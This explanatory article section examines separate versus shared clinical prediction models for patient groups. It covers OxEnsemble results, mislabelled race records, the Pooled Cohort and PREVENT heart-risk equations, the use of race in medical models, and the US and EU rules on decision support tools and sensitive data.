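*OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2026) compared methods on datasets in which the smallest group had as few as 60 patients with the condition. On HAM10000, with three age groups, training a separate classifier for each group on shared features did worse than training a single shared classifier. The smaller groups were upsampled, so the shared classifier's training was closer to balanced than to pooled.

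A group with only 60 sick patients is too small for a developer to train a separate model and check it reliably. By the rule of thumb that Rystrøm and colleagues use, a developer needs about 20 sick patients from each group for validation and another 20 for testing, which leaves about 20 for training.

Even then, the validation result is imprecise. Suppose a hospital wants a true positive rate of at least $k$ on the test set. If the group has $m$ sick patients in the validation set and $n$ in the test set, the rate on the validation set should be at least

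$$k+z\sqrt{k(1-k)\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{n}\right)},$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With $k=50\%$ and 20 sick patients in each set, the model must find 76% of the validation cases.

OxEnsemble wastes less data by training 21 classifiers on one set of frozen features. Each classifier holds out a different part of the data for validation, so a patient's data can validate one classifier and help train others. Each classifier also estimates the patient's group from the image and uses that estimate to meet a minimum true positive rate for every group. The final prediction is a majority vote.

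Rystrøm and colleagues scored each method by its best accuracy at a given minimum true positive rate, averaged over minimums from 50% to 100%. On HAM10000, a single shared classifier scored 65.7%, ordinary ensembles just under 70% and OxEnsemble 71.1%, so most of the gain came from voting. On Fitzpatrick-17k, where the smallest group was patients with the darkest skin type, a single classifier scored 51.3%, an ordinary ensemble 57.0% and OxEnsemble 67.7%, so the group-specific constraints added more than voting did. OxEnsemble achieved this without a separate model for any group.

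## What does it take to use a different model for each group in a hospital?

To use a different model for each group, a hospital must know every new patient's group, see enough patients from each group to test and monitor that group's model, and be legally allowed to let group membership affect care. Risk equations that differ by sex and race, which doctors have long used, are a practical example of this approach.

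### Missing and wrong records

Group labels are often least reliable for the patients whom separate models are meant to help. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that race and ethnicity in US administrative databases are more likely to be wrong for patients who are not White. The share of missing entries can also vary widely between racial groups in the same dataset. The quality of these labels depends partly on whether patients reported their own race or staff recorded it for them.

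Even if a hospital rarely records patients from a large group as members of a small one, those patients can make up a sizable share of the small group's training data. Suppose a hospital has 900 patients in group A and 100 in group B, and it records 2% of group A as B and 10% of group B as A. Of the 108 patients labeled B, 18 (one in six) belong to group A. Of the 892 labeled A, only 10 belong to group B.

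A wrong group label also means that a new patient gets the wrong model. In one of the invented hospitals from the previous section, the error rate for patients in group B was 20% with the pooled model, 16% with group B's own model, and 24% with group A's model. A group B patient recorded as group A therefore faces a 24% chance of an error, compared with 20% if the hospital had kept the pooled model.

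Separate models can still be better on average. Group B's error rate stays below that of the pooled model until half its patients go to the wrong model. Group A gains less from having its own model, with an error rate of 11% against 12% for the pooled model. Group B's model gets 18% of group A's patients wrong, so group A's advantage disappears once one in seven of its patients goes to the wrong model. The hospital might not notice the problem, because it would also count the misrecorded patients under the wrong group in its test results.

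Patients with no recorded group need a model too. The simplest solution is to keep a pooled model for them, which the hospital must also test and maintain.

### How attributes multiply

Two sexes, four age bands and five race categories make 40 groups. If a race category covers 5% of patients and an age band covers 10%, women in both make up about 0.25% of patients. A hospital with 50,000 patients a year would see 125 of them, and if 4% have the disease, five would be sick. The hospital would need eight years to collect the 40 sick patients that Rystrøm and colleagues' rule of thumb requires for validation and testing, and it would still have none for training.

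Monitoring 40 models also produces more false alarms. If each model's monthly check has a 5% chance of wrongly signalling a decline, the hospital can expect two false alarms a month. Stricter checks would reduce that number but take longer to detect a real decline in a small group.

The categories can also change. Were and colleagues note that the US government recently added "Middle Eastern or North African" to its standard race categories. A sixth category would raise the number of models to 48, and the eight new ones would start without any correctly labelled patients, because older records list these people under other categories. Some patients identify with several categories or none. If the hospital treated every combination of five race categories as a separate group, it would need 248 models.

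When each age band has its own model, a patient's risk estimate can jump on the birthday that moves them into the next band. A shared model with age as a continuous input avoids this.

### Heart disease equations with and without race

The best-known example of separate models in medicine is the Pooled Cohort Equations, which American heart associations published in 2013. They estimate a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Despite the name, they are an example of stratified training. "Pooled" means that the data came from several studies, but there are four separate equations, for White women, Black women, White men and Black men. Each has the form

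$$\text{risk}=1-S_g^{\exp(x\beta_g-m_g)},$$

where $x$ contains the patient's measurements, $\beta_g$ the coefficients for group $g$, $m_g$ the group's average score, and $S_g$ the share of people with that score who go ten years without a heart attack or stroke. The equation for Black women lets the effect of blood pressure change with age, while the one for White women does not.

The studies behind the equations included mostly Black and White participants, according to *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*. There are no equations for Asian or Hispanic patients, so doctors generally use the ones for White patients.

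In 2023, the American Heart Association introduced the PREVENT equations, which have separate versions for women and men but do not use race. According to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*, the equations came from data on 3.2 million adults, of whom 13% were Black, 5% Hispanic and 3% Asian. The data included over 400,000 Black people, so a lack of data is unlikely to have been the main reason for dropping race. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* attributes the decision to a scientific consensus that racial differences in cardiovascular risk have social rather than biological causes. PREVENT also adds kidney function and can include a deprivation index based on the patient's zip code.

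The next table applies the published coefficients to a 60-year-old with untreated systolic blood pressure of 150 mmHg, total cholesterol of 213 mg/dL and HDL cholesterol of 50 mg/dL. The patient does not smoke and has no diabetes or kidney disease.

| Patient | Pooled Cohort Equations | PREVENT |
|---|---|---|
| White woman | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Black woman | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| White man | 11.9% | 6.0% |
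| Black man | 11.0% | 6.0% |

Under the 2018 American cholesterol guideline, a risk of 7.5% was the usual point for considering a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. With the older equations, the Black woman would be above that threshold and the White woman below it. If a clerk had recorded the Black woman as White, her estimate would have dropped from 9.0% to 5.0%, and her doctor might not have discussed a statin with her.

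With PREVENT, all four patients would have a predicted risk below 7.5%. Fewer patients would qualify for treatment unless guidelines also lowered the threshold.

Removing race explains only part of the change. The White man's estimate also halved, mainly because the older equations overestimate today's risk. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility* puts the overestimate at 40% to 80%. If that applied equally to every group, an estimate of 9.0% would mean a real risk of about 5.0% to 6.4%. The equation for Black women would then be less accurate for this patient than the "wrong" one. Separate equations can still become outdated, and the hospital then has several to update.

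PREVENT has performed well in later tests. *Bridging the Gap* describes a validation in more than 361,000 patients, about a third of them Asian or Hispanic, in which the equations were well calibrated across racial and ethnic groups. The researchers needed patients' race for this test, although doctors do not need it to use PREVENT.

*Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations* found that the PREVENT equations estimated lower risks for people with HIV than the older equations did. The lower estimates may be a problem for some patients, because earlier studies had found that even the older equations underestimated risk in people with HIV, especially Black people and women. The new study had no data on later heart attacks or strokes, so it could not test which equations were more accurate.

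### Should a medical model use race?

Using race did harm in two cases that Were and colleagues describe. A correction in a common formula for kidney function made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed diagnosis and referral to specialists. A calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances of success, which discouraged them from attempting it. In both cases, an average difference between groups became a reason to treat individuals differently. Race is also a poor substitute for genetics, because racial categories do not correspond to distinct genetic groups.

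But leaving out race can make estimates worse if race is related to causes of disease that the model does not measure. In Khor and colleagues' models for cancer recurrence, including race improved calibration for Black patients. Were and colleagues recommend using race only when it makes a model fairer and developers understand what it stands for in their data. They also suggest replacing or supplementing it with more direct information, such as income, education and language. PREVENT's deprivation index partly does this, but it is based on zip code, which describes a neighbourhood and can be wrong about an individual.

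Removing race from a clinical model can change many decisions without clearly changing patients' health. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) studied UTICalc, which estimates the risk of urinary tract infection in feverish children under two. It recommends taking urine with a catheter, which is uncomfortable, if the risk is at least 2%. The 2018 version used race, which the 2022 version replaced with the duration of the fever and any history of urinary infections.

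| Children | Catheter newly recommended | Catheter no longer recommended | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 27 | 7 | 78 |
| Not Black | 8 | 35 | 137 |

The recommendation changed for 30% of Black children and 24% of the others. The new version also significantly narrowed the gap between the groups in the share of infections detected. But when Anderson and colleagues modelled the whole course of diagnosis and treatment, the average value of the outcomes hardly changed (0.9504 before and 0.9499 after, on a scale where higher is better). The gap in this value between Black children and the others fell from 0.015 to 0.007, but this change was not statistically significant.

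This is weak evidence that dropping race makes no difference to health. The sample had only 292 children. The new version also added two predictors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of race. And the values came from the costs of care, which may not reflect how unpleasant a catheter is for a small child.

An intermediate version from 2020 kept race in the model but alerted doctors whenever race changed the recommendation. A hospital with separate models could similarly run a patient's data through the other groups' models and show the doctor when the recommendations differ.

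### US rules on decision support tools

In both the US and the EU, the legal questions depend on when a hospital or developer uses the patient's group, such as sex or race. Every training method requires this information for testing by group, and balanced and stratified training also require it to train the models. Only separate models, or a shared model with group as an input, require it for each new patient.

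Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this to "patient care decision support tools". The current text, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. This includes formulas and calculators, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, so the heart disease equations are covered too.

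The rule bars hospitals and other covered organisations from discriminating through these tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these attributes, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These last two duties took effect on May 1, 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations*, 2024).

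The rule does not ban models from using race, sex or age. Stratified training probably triggers the duties to identify and mitigate, because the patient's attribute determines which model the hospital uses. PREVENT probably triggers them too, because it uses sex and age. A balanced model that does not take these attributes as inputs seems to avoid those two duties, but the general ban on discrimination still applies to it.

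These provisions were still in the regulations in July 2026, although a federal court had struck down the parts of the 2024 rule on gender identity in October 2025. In June 2026, HHS confirmed that it would continue to enforce the protections for race, colour, national origin, age and disability, and the remaining ones for sex.

In July 2026, HHS also ended liability for disparate impact, meaning unintentional harm to a racial group, under its Title VI rules of the Civil Rights Act. It will still consider statistical gaps as evidence of intentional discrimination. The change applies only to Title VI, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes, so it does not alter the text on decision support tools. However, Section 1557 borrows its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so it is less clear whether HHS would act against a hospital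 whose model unintentionally works worse for one racial group.

### EU rules on sensitive data

In the European Union, the main question is whether developers may use data on race at all. Data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it from developers of high-risk systems to other developers and organisations that use AI, such as hospitals.

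The use of the data must be strictly necessary, and the developer or hospital must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data.
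- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The exception already applies, but the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, do not start until August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026.

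Testing a model by race fits the exception well, and balanced training plausibly counts as correcting bias. But under the exception's conditions, a hospital may be unable to share patients' race with the company that built its model, and a developer who has deleted the data cannot use them to rebalance the next version.

Stratified training by race is harder to reconcile with an exception that requires deletion once the bias is corrected, because the hospital would need to know each new patient's race for as long as it used the models. The hospital would probably need another legal basis, such as the exception for medical care in data protection law. Separate models for men and women avoid this obstacle because sex is not a special category.
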